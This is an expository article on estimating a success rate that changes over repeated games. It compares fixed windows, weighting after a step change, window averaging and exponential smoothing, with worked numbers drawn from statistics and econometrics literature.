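# Estimating a changing success rate in repeated games: short windows, long histories and what to do with the estimate

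## The problem of estimating a success rate that changes

A success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, such as a player winning a round or a batter reaching base. It can't be observed directly, so people estimate it by counting successes and failures. If the rate never changes, it is best to count every result, and the estimate tends to improve with each round. If the rate does change, old results may be out of date, while recent results are too few to give a reliable estimate. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as "concept drift". It also arises in statistics, economics, game theory and psychology, wherever someone has to act on a record that may be out of date.

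Take a repeated game of matching pennies. Two players show heads or tails at the same moment, and the player wins the round if the coins match. The opponent has a habit of showing heads too often, so the player shows heads every time. If the opponent shows heads in 70% of rounds, the player wins 70% of them. The break-even rate is 50%, because a player who tosses the coin instead of choosing wins half the rounds against anybody. But the opponent's habits may shift. Here are forty made-up rounds, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

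| Rounds | Outcomes | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 | 7 |
| 11–20 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 7 |
| 21–30 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | 7 |
| 31–40 | 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 | 3 |

The player has won 24 of 40 rounds, so the average over all rounds is 0.60 and showing heads looks profitable. The average over the last ten rounds is 0.30, and at that rate heads is a losing move. The average over the last twenty rounds is 0.50, which is the break-even rate.

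The outcome of round t is the 1 or 0 that the player sees, and the success rate p_t is the hidden probability that the outcome is 1. A window is the most recent n outcomes, which the player averages with equal weight, ignoring older ones. The three figures above come from windows of 40, 10 and 20 outcomes. The success rate is stationary if p_t is the same in every round.

An average of past outcomes can differ from the current success rate because of bias and variance. Bias is the expected gap between the estimate and the current rate, and here it comes from outdated outcomes. Variance measures how much the estimate varies by chance. For a window of n rounds at a constant rate p, it equals p(1 − p)/n, so it shrinks as the window grows. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the current rate, equals the squared bias plus the variance. There is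 no cross term because the chance errors average to zero.

The results of the forty rounds could reflect chance or a change in the success rate. The rate may have been 0.6 throughout, and the player had bad luck at the end. Or it may have been 0.7 for thirty rounds, then fallen to 0.3 when the opponent changed habits.

| True story | Estimate | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
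| 0.6 throughout | all 40 rounds | 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 throughout | last 10 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 0.7, then 0.3 | all 40 rounds | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.095 |
| 0.7, then 0.3 | last 10 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Discarding thirty rounds quadruples the error if the rate was constant, but keeping them more than quadruples it if the rate fell. *Parameter Estimation in Abruptly Changing Dynamic Environments* (2019) notes that no unbiased estimator of a constant rate has a smaller variance than the average of all rounds, but that this average adjusts very slowly when the rate changes. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) call the error from using too few rounds statistical error and the error from using outdated rounds drift error. The best window length depends on how fast the rate changes.

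A player cannot tell from the outcomes alone whether a run of losses reflects a lower success rate or chance. At a constant rate of 0.6, a given block of ten rounds contains three wins or fewer about once in eighteen times. Such a block is only weak evidence of a change, and a player who checks the last ten results after every round of a long game will eventually see one even if the rate stays the same.

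After round t the player estimates p_t, the rate that produced the latest outcome, but the next decision depends on p_{t+1}. The two are nearly equal if the rate moves slowly, but the distinction matters a great deal if the opponent can react between rounds. For this reason, Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, write p_{t−1} for the rate that produces the outcome of game t and judge a choice made after that game by p_t, which the opponent may already have altered. They compare an opponent who keeps the player's winning chance high permanently with one who keeps it high for n games and then lowers it. The first n outcomes have the same distribution under both, so no number of past wins can rule out a drop immediately after the last one.

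### Three sources of change

The success rate may drift, moving a little from round to round. A tiring opponent makes slightly more mistakes over an evening, and a beginner makes slightly fewer. The rate may also make a step change, moving suddenly to a new level and staying there for a while. It may also change because another player responds to what the player does.

The literature on data streams has more categories than this. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) separates "incremental" change, in which one source of data evolves continuously, from "gradual" change, in which an old source and a new one coexist for a time and the new one's share of the observations grows. If wins and losses are independent, the two kinds of change look the same. Suppose a round comes from the old habit with probability 0.8 and from the new one with probability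 0.2, and those habits give success rates of 0.7 and 0.3. The player then wins with probability 0.62, just as if a single rate had fallen from 0.7 to 0.62. Both cases therefore count as drift. Change can also recur, as when public transport has one pattern on workdays and another at weekends, which makes some old outcomes relevant again.

There is evidence of step changes in actual play. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) had volunteers play 300 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against a program that updated its prediction of their next move after every round. They analysed 298 players, looking for simple habits such as "after a win, switch to the move that beats the last one", and estimated how closely a player followed each habit from a sliding window of just three relevant rounds. Habits seemed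 to switch on and off abruptly. The players' wins minus losses rose sharply around the detected switches, as one would expect if the program's predictions had just become outdated. However, when the researchers tested the method on simulated players with known switching times, it also detected many switches that never happened. A three-round window is short enough to catch a habit that lasts for ten rounds, but it is also short enough that a run of luck can look like a habit.

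Change through response is defined by its cause, so an opponent who learns can produce either drift or a step change. Lyu and Xu illustrate this with a small game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent begins by taking two. If the player also takes two, four stones remain, and the opponent can force a win by taking one. The player wins only if the opponent misses this move, and the opponent becomes less likely to miss it each time the position comes up. The record of past wins therefore overstates the chance of the next one, and repeating the position to extend the record gives the opponent more chances to learn.

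In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of predictive models, Fybish and Susnjak (2026) make the same distinction between exogenous change, which comes from outside, and endogenous change, which follows from the decisions the model prompts. In their example, a hospital predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. An ageing population changes the readmission rate whatever the hospital predicts. The rate also changes when the hospital uses its predictions to offer follow-up visits to high-risk patients, and if a visit works, the forecast for that patient turns out wrong.

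It can be hard to tell why a success rate is changing, because averaging the outcomes can alter the shape of the change. In baseball, batters do better the more often they face the same pitcher in a game. Earlier analysts averaged results separately for the first, second and third time through the nine-man batting order, saw the averages rise, and concluded that batters learn a pitcher's habits in jumps. Brill, Deshpande and Wyner (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of the time through the order penalty in baseball*, fitted a model that allowed both a steady trend and a jump at each new turn through the order. In the 2017 season they found little sign of jumps and a steady rise in batters' expected results. When they averaged that smooth curve over blocks of nine batters, a rise of roughly one and a half points per batter produced steps of about 13 points between blocks, on a scale where a typical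 batter scores about 315. Fatigue would explain a steady decline in the pitcher's performance, and learning would more naturally explain jumps, but Brill and colleagues don't name a cause because they did not measure fatigue and pitchers also change their choice of pitches during a game.

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue in *The Window Dilemma* that this is a general problem, because the change an analyst perceives depends on both the window and the process behind the data. In their example, the average of a quantity rises in small increments over a hundred time steps. An analyst who splits the record in the middle and compares the halves gets two distributions, neither of which matches the distribution at the start or the end.

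### Why some assumption about change is unavoidable

The forty rounds of matching pennies could also be explained without luck, if the success rate was 1 in every round the player won and 0 in every round the player lost. This explanation gives the exact sequence of outcomes a probability of 1. A constant rate of 0.6 gives it a probability of about 2 in a trillion, and a drop from 0.7 to 0.3 after round 30 gives it about 24 in a trillion. A player who always accepts the path of rates that best fits the outcomes will therefore end up with one that just repeats them, and that path contains no information about round 41.

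Playing longer does not help, because every round adds one outcome and one unknown rate. Mazzetto and Upfal make this point about drifting data in general, noting that with only one observation from each round's distribution, it is often impossible to estimate how much the distribution has moved. Several observations per round would help. If a thousand players could face the same opponent, in the same state of mind, in round 31, we could use their results to estimate p_31 to within a couple of percentage points.

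Sometimes a player cannot tell from the outcomes which of two accounts is correct. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example involving "bandits", problems in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. One option's success rate is redrawn before every round, as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its outcomes have exactly the same probabilities as those of an option with a constant rate of 0.5, even though after a win p_t is 1 under the first description and 0.5 under the second. Estimating p_t is therefore useful only if the rate stays at least roughly the same from one round to the next.

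Liu and colleagues conclude that a definition of "stationary" should not refer to hidden rates, and other authors use the word in other ways. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) calls rewards stationary only if their joint probability stays the same under any reordering. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) explains that in the theory of stochastic processes, a rate that wanders can still count as stationary, provided nobody could predict in advance that some rounds will differ from others. The plainer meaning, a success rate that stays the same in every round, is the useful one for weighing old outcomes against new, though it is a claim about something hidden.

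*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers yes-or-no outcomes whose probability may depend in any way on some feature of the case, where no two cases share the same feature. If an interval is required to contain the next case's success probability 95% of the time, whatever the dependence, it will be very wide. Even if the true probability is 0.5 in every case, the interval must on average cover at least 95% of the range from 0 to 1, however many cases there are. Barber's theorem assumes that cases are independent draws from one fixed population, so it does not strictly apply to a game in progress. But the round number resembles a feature that never repeats, and the same obstacle arises, because a method that must allow for every possible pattern cannot narrow its interval when the true pattern is simple.

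Estimating a changing success rate is a modest version of the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones relies on a principle of uniformity, that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". As Henderson reconstructs the argument in *The Problem of Induction*, pure logic cannot establish this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience already relies on it. The player of a repeated game cannot assume complete uniformity, since opponents do change, but with no uniformity at all the record would be worthless. The player therefore needs an assumption about how much the rate can move and how often. *Online Tracking of a Predictable Drifting Parameter of a Time Series* (2013) makes a similar point,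 that we should not expect to track a parameter that changes arbitrarily between observations, so we have to specify how it may vary before choosing how quickly to update.

Even if a player's success rate does change, recent results are noisy evidence of its current value. Suppose a player has two states, a normal one with a rate of 0.5 and a "hot" one with a rate of 0.7, each equally common and each lasting for many rounds. The chance that the player is hot is about 73% after three straight wins and about 18% after three straight losses. The average success rates after such runs are therefore about 0.65 and 0.54, a gap of 11 points, although the two states differ by 20. *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2019) describes this underestimate in studies of basketball shooting.

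Every method of estimating a changing rate assumes something about how the past resembles the present. Averaging over a fixed window assumes that the rate has stayed about the same for n rounds and that older outcomes are irrelevant. Giving each outcome slightly less weight than the one after it assumes that relevance fades at a steady pace. Restarting the count after detecting a change assumes that the rate stays constant for long stretches and then changes suddenly. Methods that use the data to choose the window assume less about the speed of change, but they still treat recent rounds as alike until the outcomes give enough evidence that they are not.

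## The error of a fixed window

A fixed window is the simplest of these methods, and a player who knew how the success rate changes could calculate the best window length. Economists have worked out much of the theory because they have to decide how many years of data to use when they forecast inflation or growth.

The success rate estimated from a window of n outcomes has a variance of about v/n, where v is p(1 − p) and p is the true success rate. At a rate of 0.5, v is 0.25, and at 0.3 or 0.7 it is still 0.21, so treating v as a constant 0.25 causes little error while the rate stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Near 0 or 1, v is much smaller, and the best windows are shorter than the ones calculated here.

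### Steady drift

Suppose the success rate rises by d every round, so that i rounds ago it was p_t − i·d. The last n outcomes are (n − 1)/2 rounds old on average, so the expected value of their average is p_t − d(n − 1)/2. This is the success rate at the middle of the window, so the estimate lags behind the current rate by about half the window's length. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recommends a window centred on the date of interest for describing the past, which removes this lag. A player cannot use a centred window during a game, because half of its outcomes have not happened yet.

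Adding the variance to the squared bias gives

mean squared error = v/n + d²(n − 1)²/4.

Lengthening the window by one outcome lowers the variance by about v/n² and raises the squared bias by about d²n/2. The two effects balance at the best window length, which is about (2v/d²)^(1/3) outcomes. For a drift of 0.002 per round, which moves the rate by 0.1 in fifty rounds, the best window is about 50 outcomes. The table gives the root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the success rate.

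| Window | Chance error, √(v/n) | Lag, d(n − 1)/2 | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.049 | 0.086 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.199 | 0.202 |

A window of 200, four times the best length of 50, has a larger error than a window of 10, one fifth of it. This is because the squared bias grows with the square of the length, while the variance falls only in inverse proportion to the length. The error changes little near the best length, and windows of 35 and 70 both give about 0.091.

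Because of the cube root, the best window changes fairly slowly with the speed of drift. If the rate drifts eight times more slowly, the best window is four times longer and the error halves. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) obtains the same rule for an average that may move by at most Δ per period, with a best window of order Δ^(−2/3) and an error of order Δ^(1/3). It cites an older result that no method can achieve an error of smaller order.

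Economists usually write the rule in terms of the length of the record. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014), in *Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters*, treat the changing quantity as a smooth curve over a record of T observations and prove that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3). This agrees with the cube-root rule, because if the curve is the same however large T is, the drift per observation, d, is proportional to 1/T, and (1/d²)^(1/3) is then proportional to T^(2/3). Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, extends the analysis to forecasts whose predictors must themselves be estimated from many economic series. With a window of R observations, the error in the forecasting coefficients is of order 1/√R + R/T, where the first term is due to chance and the second to drift. The two terms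 balance when R is proportional to T^(2/3).

If the drift is steady, a player could remove the lag by fitting a straight line to the last n outcomes and taking its value at the latest round. But the end of a fitted line has about four times the variance of a plain average. With 50 outcomes the line's error is about 0.139, much worse than the average's 0.086. With 200 outcomes it is about 0.070, which is better than a plain average over any window at this drift, provided the rate has moved in a straight line for all 200 rounds.

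### Random drift

The rate may instead wander, each round taking an independent step up or down with mean zero and standard deviation s. The rate i rounds ago then differs from the current one by the sum of i steps, which has variance i·s². This difference averages to zero over many games, but it is still an error in any one game, so its average square is the relevant measure.

Consider the step that took place j rounds ago. It separates the current rate from the n − j oldest outcomes in the window, so it moves the window's average away from the current rate by (n − j)/n times the size of the step. Squaring these contributions and adding them up gives s²(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n), which is about s²n/3. The mean squared error is therefore about

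v/n + s²n/3,

and it is smallest near n = √(3v)/s. For steps of 0.01 the best window is about 87 outcomes, and the root mean squared error is about 0.076. Here a rate that moves half as fast has a best window twice as long.

Tschumitschew and Klawonn (2016), in *Effects of drift and noise on the optimal sliding window size*, derive the exact version for predicting the next round's rate. Their best window is √(1/2 + 3v/s²), which also minimizes the error in estimating the current rate. They assume normally distributed noise, but the calculation uses only the noise's variance, v, so the result also applies to wins and losses as long as v stays roughly constant. When the standard deviation of the noise is five times that of the steps, their formula gives a window of only about nine observations.

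The next table compares the two kinds of drift, with the steady drift at 0.002 per round and the random steps at 0.01.

| Window | Error under steady drift | Error under random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| 50 | 0.086 | 0.081 |
| 87 | 0.101 | 0.076 |
| 200 | 0.202 | 0.089 |

The best window is longer for random drift than for steady drift, even though the random steps are five times larger, because random steps partly cancel. After 100 rounds, the steady drift has moved the rate by 0.2, and the random drift has typically moved it by about 0.1. To choose the best window, a player therefore needs to know the kind of drift as well as the step size. A player who knows both step sizes but not which kind of drift is occurring does better with a window of 50 rounds than 87, because using 50 under random drift increases the error only slightly, and by less than using 87 under steady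 drift.

If the success rate also depends on circumstances, one window may not suit every part of the estimate. Tschumitschew and Klawonn fit a line whose slope and intercept both drift, and find that each has its own best window, which depends on how fast it drifts. Inoue and colleagues also warn that a single window may be wrong for some of a model's coefficients, and they expect their method to do worse when there are many predictors.

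### A step change

Suppose the rate jumped by D exactly k rounds ago and has been constant since. An average of the k outcomes since the jump is unbiased, with variance v/k. Now add m outcomes from before the jump. They make up a share m/(k + m) of the window and are each off by D on average, so

mean squared error = v/(k + m) + D²m²/(k + m)².

It may seem obvious that m should be zero. But one old outcome among many new ones shifts the average by only D/(k + 1), and the square of that is tiny. It also reduces the variance, by about v/k². If D is less than 0.5, the first old outcome always helps. The squared bias then grows faster than the variance falls, and the error is smallest at

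m = vk/(2D²k − v).

If 2D²k is no larger than v, there is no such minimum, and the player should keep every old outcome, however many there are.

Take a jump of 0.2 that happened 20 rounds ago. Then 2D²k is 1.6, and the formula gives m = 5/1.35, or about 4 older outcomes. The root mean squared error falls from 0.112 with none to 0.107 with four, which is a small gain. For a jump of 0.05, 2D²k is only 0.1 and the player should keep everything. With 80 older outcomes, the error is then 0.064, a little over half of the 0.112 that comes from discarding them. The best number of older outcomes changes with the size of the jump and the time since it happened:

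| Rounds since the jump | Jump of 0.05 | Jump of 0.1 | Jump of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | all | all | 8 |
| 20 | all | 33 | 4 |
| 50 | all | 17 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 14 | 3 |

In the forty rounds of matching pennies, the rate may have fallen from 0.7 to 0.3 ten rounds before the end. For a drop that large, the formula includes about one outcome from before the fall, so the simple rule of restarting the count is nearly right.

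The formula is a special case of a result in Pesaran and Timmermann's *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006). They show that including data from before a structural break, the economists' term for a step change, often makes forecasts more accurate, even when the forecaster knows the date of the break. The usual advice had been to estimate a model only from data after the latest break. In their model, the best share of older data is larger when the break is small, when there are few observations after it, and when the noise was lower before the break than after it.

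Their point about noise implies that, for wins and losses, the best window depends on whether the rate rose or fell, because the variance p(1 − p) changes with the rate p. Suppose the rate fell from 0.95 to 0.85 twenty rounds ago. The old outcomes have a variance of 0.05 and the new ones 0.13, and the best window includes about 12 old outcomes. If the rate instead rose by the same amount, from 0.85 to 0.95, the best window includes no old outcomes, because they are so much noisier than the new ones.

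A window gives each past outcome either full weight or none. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) drop that restriction in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* and find that after a single break it is best to give one weight to every observation since the break and a lower weight to every observation before it. If the success rate jumps by 0.2, with twenty outcomes since the jump and eighty before it, each new outcome should count about fourteen times as much as each old one. The error is then about 0.098, compared with 0.107 for the best window.

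They also show that after several breaks, the observations since the latest one should not always get the most weight. If a success rate was 0.3, then 0.7, and is now 0.5, the errors from the two earlier stretches have opposite signs, so an average that covers both can be close to the current rate. A player would have to know all three rates to exploit this on purpose.

### When the speed, date or size of the change is unknown

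All these formulas need a value that the player does not observe, d for the cube-root rule and s for the square-root rule. Inoue and colleagues note that their T^(2/3) result cannot be used by itself in practice because the constant in front is unknown. So they fit a line to a fairly long stretch of recent data and take its end point as a provisional estimate of the current value. Then they choose the window whose plain average is closest to that estimate, weighting the difference by the current values of the predictors if the model has any. A very short window could come close by luck, so they consider only windows within a set range. With 200 observations, the narrowest range they try runs from about 51 to 137. If a preliminary test finds no sign of change, they use the whole record.

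They tested this on quarterly forecasts of the US economy from 1984 to 2014, against a fixed window of 40 quarters. For output growth their method often did better, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. For inflation it hardly improved on the fixed window, especially at short horizons, which they attribute to the stable coefficients of inflation models over the period. It also did less well in the 2007–2009 recession, which they blame on an outlier that a method built for smooth change cannot handle.

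Step changes are harder, because the formula for m needs both the date and the size of the jump, and m is very sensitive to the size. In the earlier example of a jump of 0.2 twenty rounds ago, suppose the player knows the date and has a long earlier record. The player can estimate the size by comparing the averages before and after the jump. But an average of twenty outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.11, so the estimate could easily be 0.09 or 0.31. With an estimate of 0.31, the player includes one older outcome, which is harmless. With an estimate of 0.09, the player includes nearly seventy, and the error is about 0.16. Discarding all the old outcomes would have given an error of 0.112, and the best m would have reduced that only to 0.107.

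The date is uncertain as well. Pesaran and colleagues calculate that, in a record of T observations, uncertainty about the date of a break shifts the best weights by an amount of order 1/T, and uncertainty about its size by an amount of order 1/T². They conclude that dating a break correctly is generally more important than knowing its size. They simulated records of 100 observations with a break ten observations before the end, and compared the best window with a forecast from the whole record. When they knew the date and size of the break, the best window cut the mean squared forecast error by 10 percent for a break of half a standard deviation of the noise, and by 40 percent for a break of one standard deviation. When they had to estimate the date and size, the reductions were 1 percent and 28 percent. For a break of two standard deviations, estimating them barely changed the reduction.

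These sizes are very large for a success rate. At a rate near 0.5, the standard deviation of a single win or loss is 0.5, so a break of half a standard deviation is a jump of 0.25. A break of one standard deviation would move a player's success rate from 0.25 to 0.75, and a break of two would move it from 0 to 1. Over a hundred rounds or so, most realistic changes in a player's success rate are small enough that having to estimate the date of the change removes much of the benefit.

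It may then be better to ignore a change. In *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, Boot and Pick (2017) ask how large a break must be before a forecast from the later data alone beats one from the whole record. If the date of the break is known, the threshold is one standard deviation of the forecast distribution. For twenty games after the change, following a long earlier record, that is a jump of about 0.11 in the success rate. If the date has to be estimated, the threshold can be as high as three standard deviations, or roughly 0.34. They built a test around this threshold and applied it to many US economic and financial series. It found breaks a third to a half as often as a standard test for any change. Forecasts that allowed only for these breaks were more accurate on average than those that allowed for every break the standard test found.

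Pesaran and Timmermann propose two methods that do not require the date of a break. In cross-validation, the forecaster sets aside the last quarter of the record and tries many starting points for the window. For each starting point, the forecaster predicts every observation in that last quarter using only the data between the starting point and the observation. The starting point with the smallest average squared error sets the window for the real forecast. The other method, which they call pooling, averages the forecasts from every possible window.

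The comparison used 5,000 simulated records in which one variable depended partly on the previous value of another. The table covers records of 100 observations. The strength of that link rose by half (the small break) or doubled (the large one) after observation 75. Each figure is a method's mean squared forecast error relative to that of a forecast from the whole record, so lower is better.

| Method | No break | Small break | Large break |
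|---|---|---|---|
| Data after the break, true date known | – | 0.750 | 0.369 |
| Data after the break, date estimated | 1.017 | 0.863 | 0.400 |
| Cross-validation, no date used | 1.032 | 0.828 | 0.559 |
| Average over all windows, no date used | 1.030 | 0.791 | 0.563 |

For the small break, both methods that ignore the date beat the one that estimates it. For the large break, the date is easy to find and the order reverses. Cross-validation was at a disadvantage here because it set aside 25 observations and required at least ten more to start from, so every window it could choose contained some data from before the break. When the large break came at observation 50, cross-validation did about as well as estimating the date (0.493 against 0.487). Pesaran and Timmermann also put the estimated date and size into the formula for the best number of older observations, but this generally did slightly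 worse than dropping the older data entirely.

Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, analyse averaging over windows in more detail, starting with a series whose mean jumps once. Their formula for the error of a single window is the step-change formula above plus the unavoidable noise of the next observation, so their results are easy to convert into wins and losses. The next table is for a record of 100 rounds in which any jump happened 20 rounds ago. The averaging method takes the mean of the estimates from every window of 5 to 100 rounds.

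| Estimate | No jump | Jump of 0.05 | Jump of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 rounds | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.168 |
| Last 20 rounds | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Average over windows | 0.067 | 0.071 | 0.121 |
| Best single window, date and size known | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.107 |

Averaging across windows is never the best choice in this table, but its error is never far from the best. The last 20 rounds are the right ones to use after a jump of 0.2 only because the player knows when the jump took place. Pesaran and Pick prove that, after a single jump, averaging always has a smaller bias than using only the longest window in the average, if that window reaches back past the jump. The variance can be larger or smaller, so using the whole record still gives a smaller error than averaging if the jump is small enough.

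They also compared averaging with restarting at an estimated date, in 10,000 simulated records of 100 observations. For a jump of 0.4 standard deviations twenty observations before the end, equivalent to the jump of 0.2 in the table, restarting did worse than averaging by 0.164 times the variance of a single observation. If the same holds for wins and losses, restarting at an estimated date gives an error of about 0.23, which is twice the error of restarting at the true date and more than the 0.168 from never restarting. Restarting did better than averaging only when the jump was a full standard deviation.

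The evidence from real data is weaker. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on futures for twenty stock market indices, using data up to November 2008. Averaging over ten windows within the last 156 weeks gave errors 3.2 percent smaller than restarting at estimated breaks, a statistically significant difference for 40 percent of the indices. But a single window of 85 weeks did just as well on average, and using the whole record was only about 0.2 percent worse than averaging. Weekly returns are so noisy that any reasonably long window gives similar forecasts, and the main finding is that estimating break dates made forecasts worse.

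Averaging over windows also weights past outcomes by age. The latest outcome is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest, so older outcomes count for less and less, without a sharp cut-off. Pesaran and Pick find that, in a record of 100 observations, these weights fall more gently than exponential weights that shrink by 5 percent per observation.

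## Forgetting gradually

A player can avoid the sharp cut-off of a window by keeping one running estimate and moving it part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate).

The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap between the estimate and the latest result that the estimate closes after each game. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If α is 0.1, an estimate of 0.70 rises to 0.73 after a win and falls to 0.63 after a loss.

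Suppose the player in the forty rounds of matching pennies starts with an estimate of 0.5 and uses α = 0.1. The estimate is 0.71 after round 30 and falls to 0.44 over the bad last ten rounds. This is between the averages of the last ten and the last twenty outcomes, and below the break-even rate.

The same update can be written as (1 − α) × old estimate + α × outcome. The old estimate was formed the same way, so an outcome loses a fraction α of its weight in every later round. An outcome i rounds before the latest therefore has weight α(1 − α)^i. At α = 0.1, the latest outcome has weight 0.1, the one before it 0.09 and the one before that 0.081, and the last ten together have about 65% of the weight. The starting guess keeps a weight of (1 − α)^t after t rounds, which is 1.5% after forty.

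Forecasters call this method exponential smoothing. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces it to Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy, who developed it in 1944 to track submarines. A mechanical device used his model to estimate a submarine's speed and calculate where a destroyer should aim its depth charges. In the 1950s the Navy adopted it to forecast demand for spare parts, because the method needed less stored data than moving averages. A player using a window of 100 outcomes has to store all 100 to know which one to drop next, whereas the running estimate is a single number.

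### Effective memory

The effective memory of a weighting is the length of the window that has the same variance. If each outcome has variance v, the variance of the weighted average is v times the sum of the squared weights. For exponential weights that sum is α²/(1 − (1 − α)²), or α/(2 − α). Setting vα/(2 − α) equal to v/n gives

n = 2/α − 1.

A learning rate of 0.1 therefore has an effective memory of 19 rounds, and a learning rate of 0.02 has one of 99.

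The weighted average age of the outcomes is (1 − α)/α rounds, the same as for a window of 2/α − 1 outcomes. Under steady drift the bias depends only on this age, so exponential weighting and the matching window have the same bias. They also have the same variance, and therefore the same error. For a drift of 0.002 per round, the best window is about 50 outcomes and the best α is about 0.04.

The exponential average and the window respond differently to a sudden change in the success rate. Suppose α = 0.02, the window is 99 rounds and the rate jumps by 0.2. The first new outcome has a weight of 2% in the exponential average and about 1% in the window, so the exponential average starts to adjust twice as fast. Twenty rounds after the jump, its bias is 0.134, against 0.160 for the window. But after 99 rounds the window contains no old outcomes, while the exponential average still has a bias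 of 0.027.

A player who knew that the rate had jumped by 0.2 twenty rounds ago would do best with an α of about 0.06. This gives a root mean squared error of 0.105, slightly below the 0.107 of the best window. A few rounds later a smaller α would be better, so no fixed learning rate stays optimal.

### When exponential weighting is the best method

In the 1950s the economist Milton Friedman argued that people base their spending on "permanent income", the lasting part of their income, and he estimated it with exponentially declining weights on current and past income. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that Friedman justified these weights only informally, as a plausible way to forecast. In a 1960 paper, John Muth looked for a process that would make Friedman's rule optimal, and found one in which the observed series is a hidden random walk plus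 independent noise. The random walk is permanent income, and the noise is anything that affects income for only one period.

Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, points out that the result was already in the Swedish statistician Herman Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis. It is easy to miss there because Wold developed it at various points over two chapters and never stated it as a single theorem.

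A success rate under random drift fits Muth's description, with steps of standard deviation s and chance error of variance v. The best α follows from a short calculation with the Kalman filter, a method that tracks an estimate together with its uncertainty. After many rounds the uncertainty settles down, and each round then goes as follows:

1. The estimate has some mean squared error P after the latest outcome.
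2. The rate takes a new step, which raises the error to P + s².
3. The player sees a new outcome with noise variance v. The best fraction of the gap to close is α = (P + s²)/(P + s² + v), which is large when the old estimate is poor compared with the outcome.
4. The update multiplies the error by 1 − α, and this must bring it back to P.

Steps 3 and 4 together imply that P = αv. Substituting this back gives α² = q(1 − α), where q = s²/v, and the positive solution is

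α = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

For steps of 0.01 and v = 0.25, q is 0.0004 and α is 0.0198, which gives an effective memory of 100 rounds. The mean squared error is αv, about 0.005, compared with about 0.0057 for the best window. When the steps are small, α is close to s/√v, so near a success rate of 0.5 the best learning rate is about twice the typical step.

QuantEcon's example has steps with a standard deviation of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. The formula gives α = 0.181, or an effective memory of about ten observations, close to Tschumitschew and Klawonn's best window of nine for the same ratio. According to the lecture, the current estimate is the best linear forecast at every horizon. Because the steps of a random walk are unpredictable, the player has no reason to expect a different rate in fifty rounds than in the next one.

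Muth's result is weaker for wins and losses than for income. The rule is the best linear forecast: no other fixed weighting of past outcomes has a smaller expected squared error. A nonlinear method could do better, because wins and losses are not normally distributed and their variance depends on the rate. A success rate also cannot follow a random walk forever, because it must stay between 0 and 1. With steps of 0.01, the walk's standard deviation reaches 0.5 after 2,500 rounds, and many such walks would have left that range. This problem is small over a few hundred rounds if the rate starts near 0.5.

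### Length matters more than shape

The best window's mean squared error is about 15% higher than that of the best exponential weights. Choosing the wrong memory length increases the error much more. The table shows mean squared errors for the same drift, with α at its best value, at four times that value and at a quarter of it.

| α | Effective memory | Exponential weights | Window of that length |
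|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 24 | 0.0110 | 0.0112 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0.0050 | 0.0058 |
| 0.005 | 399 | 0.0106 | 0.0139 |

When the steps are small, a learning rate r times its best value multiplies the mean squared error by about (r + 1/r)/2. A twofold mistake in either direction therefore raises the error by 25%, and a fourfold mistake more than doubles it. A mistake by a factor of about 1.7 raises the error as much as using the best window instead. For a player with only a rough idea of how fast the success rate moves, the length of the memory therefore matters more than its shape. Exponential weights do have one practical advantage over a window, because their error grows less when the memory is too long.

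The difference between the two methods looks even smaller in forecasts of single outcomes. *Some properties of a simple moving average when applied to forecasting* (1999) finds that, for a steady-state model of this kind, the best simple moving average has a forecast-error variance typically less than 3% above that of exponential weighting. This fits with the 15%, because a forecast error also includes the chance variation in the next outcome, which no method can remove. The best window's forecast-error variance is 2.5% higher in QuantEcon's example and only 0.3% higher for a success rate with steps of 0.01. The 1999 paper suggests that such small differences may explain why empirical comparisons of the two methods have been inconclusive.

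A bad learning rate is hard to notice for the same reason. Using α = 0.08 when 0.02 is best more than doubles the error in the estimated rate, but the average squared error in predicting the next outcome rises only from about 0.255 to 0.261. A player would need a long record to see this difference.

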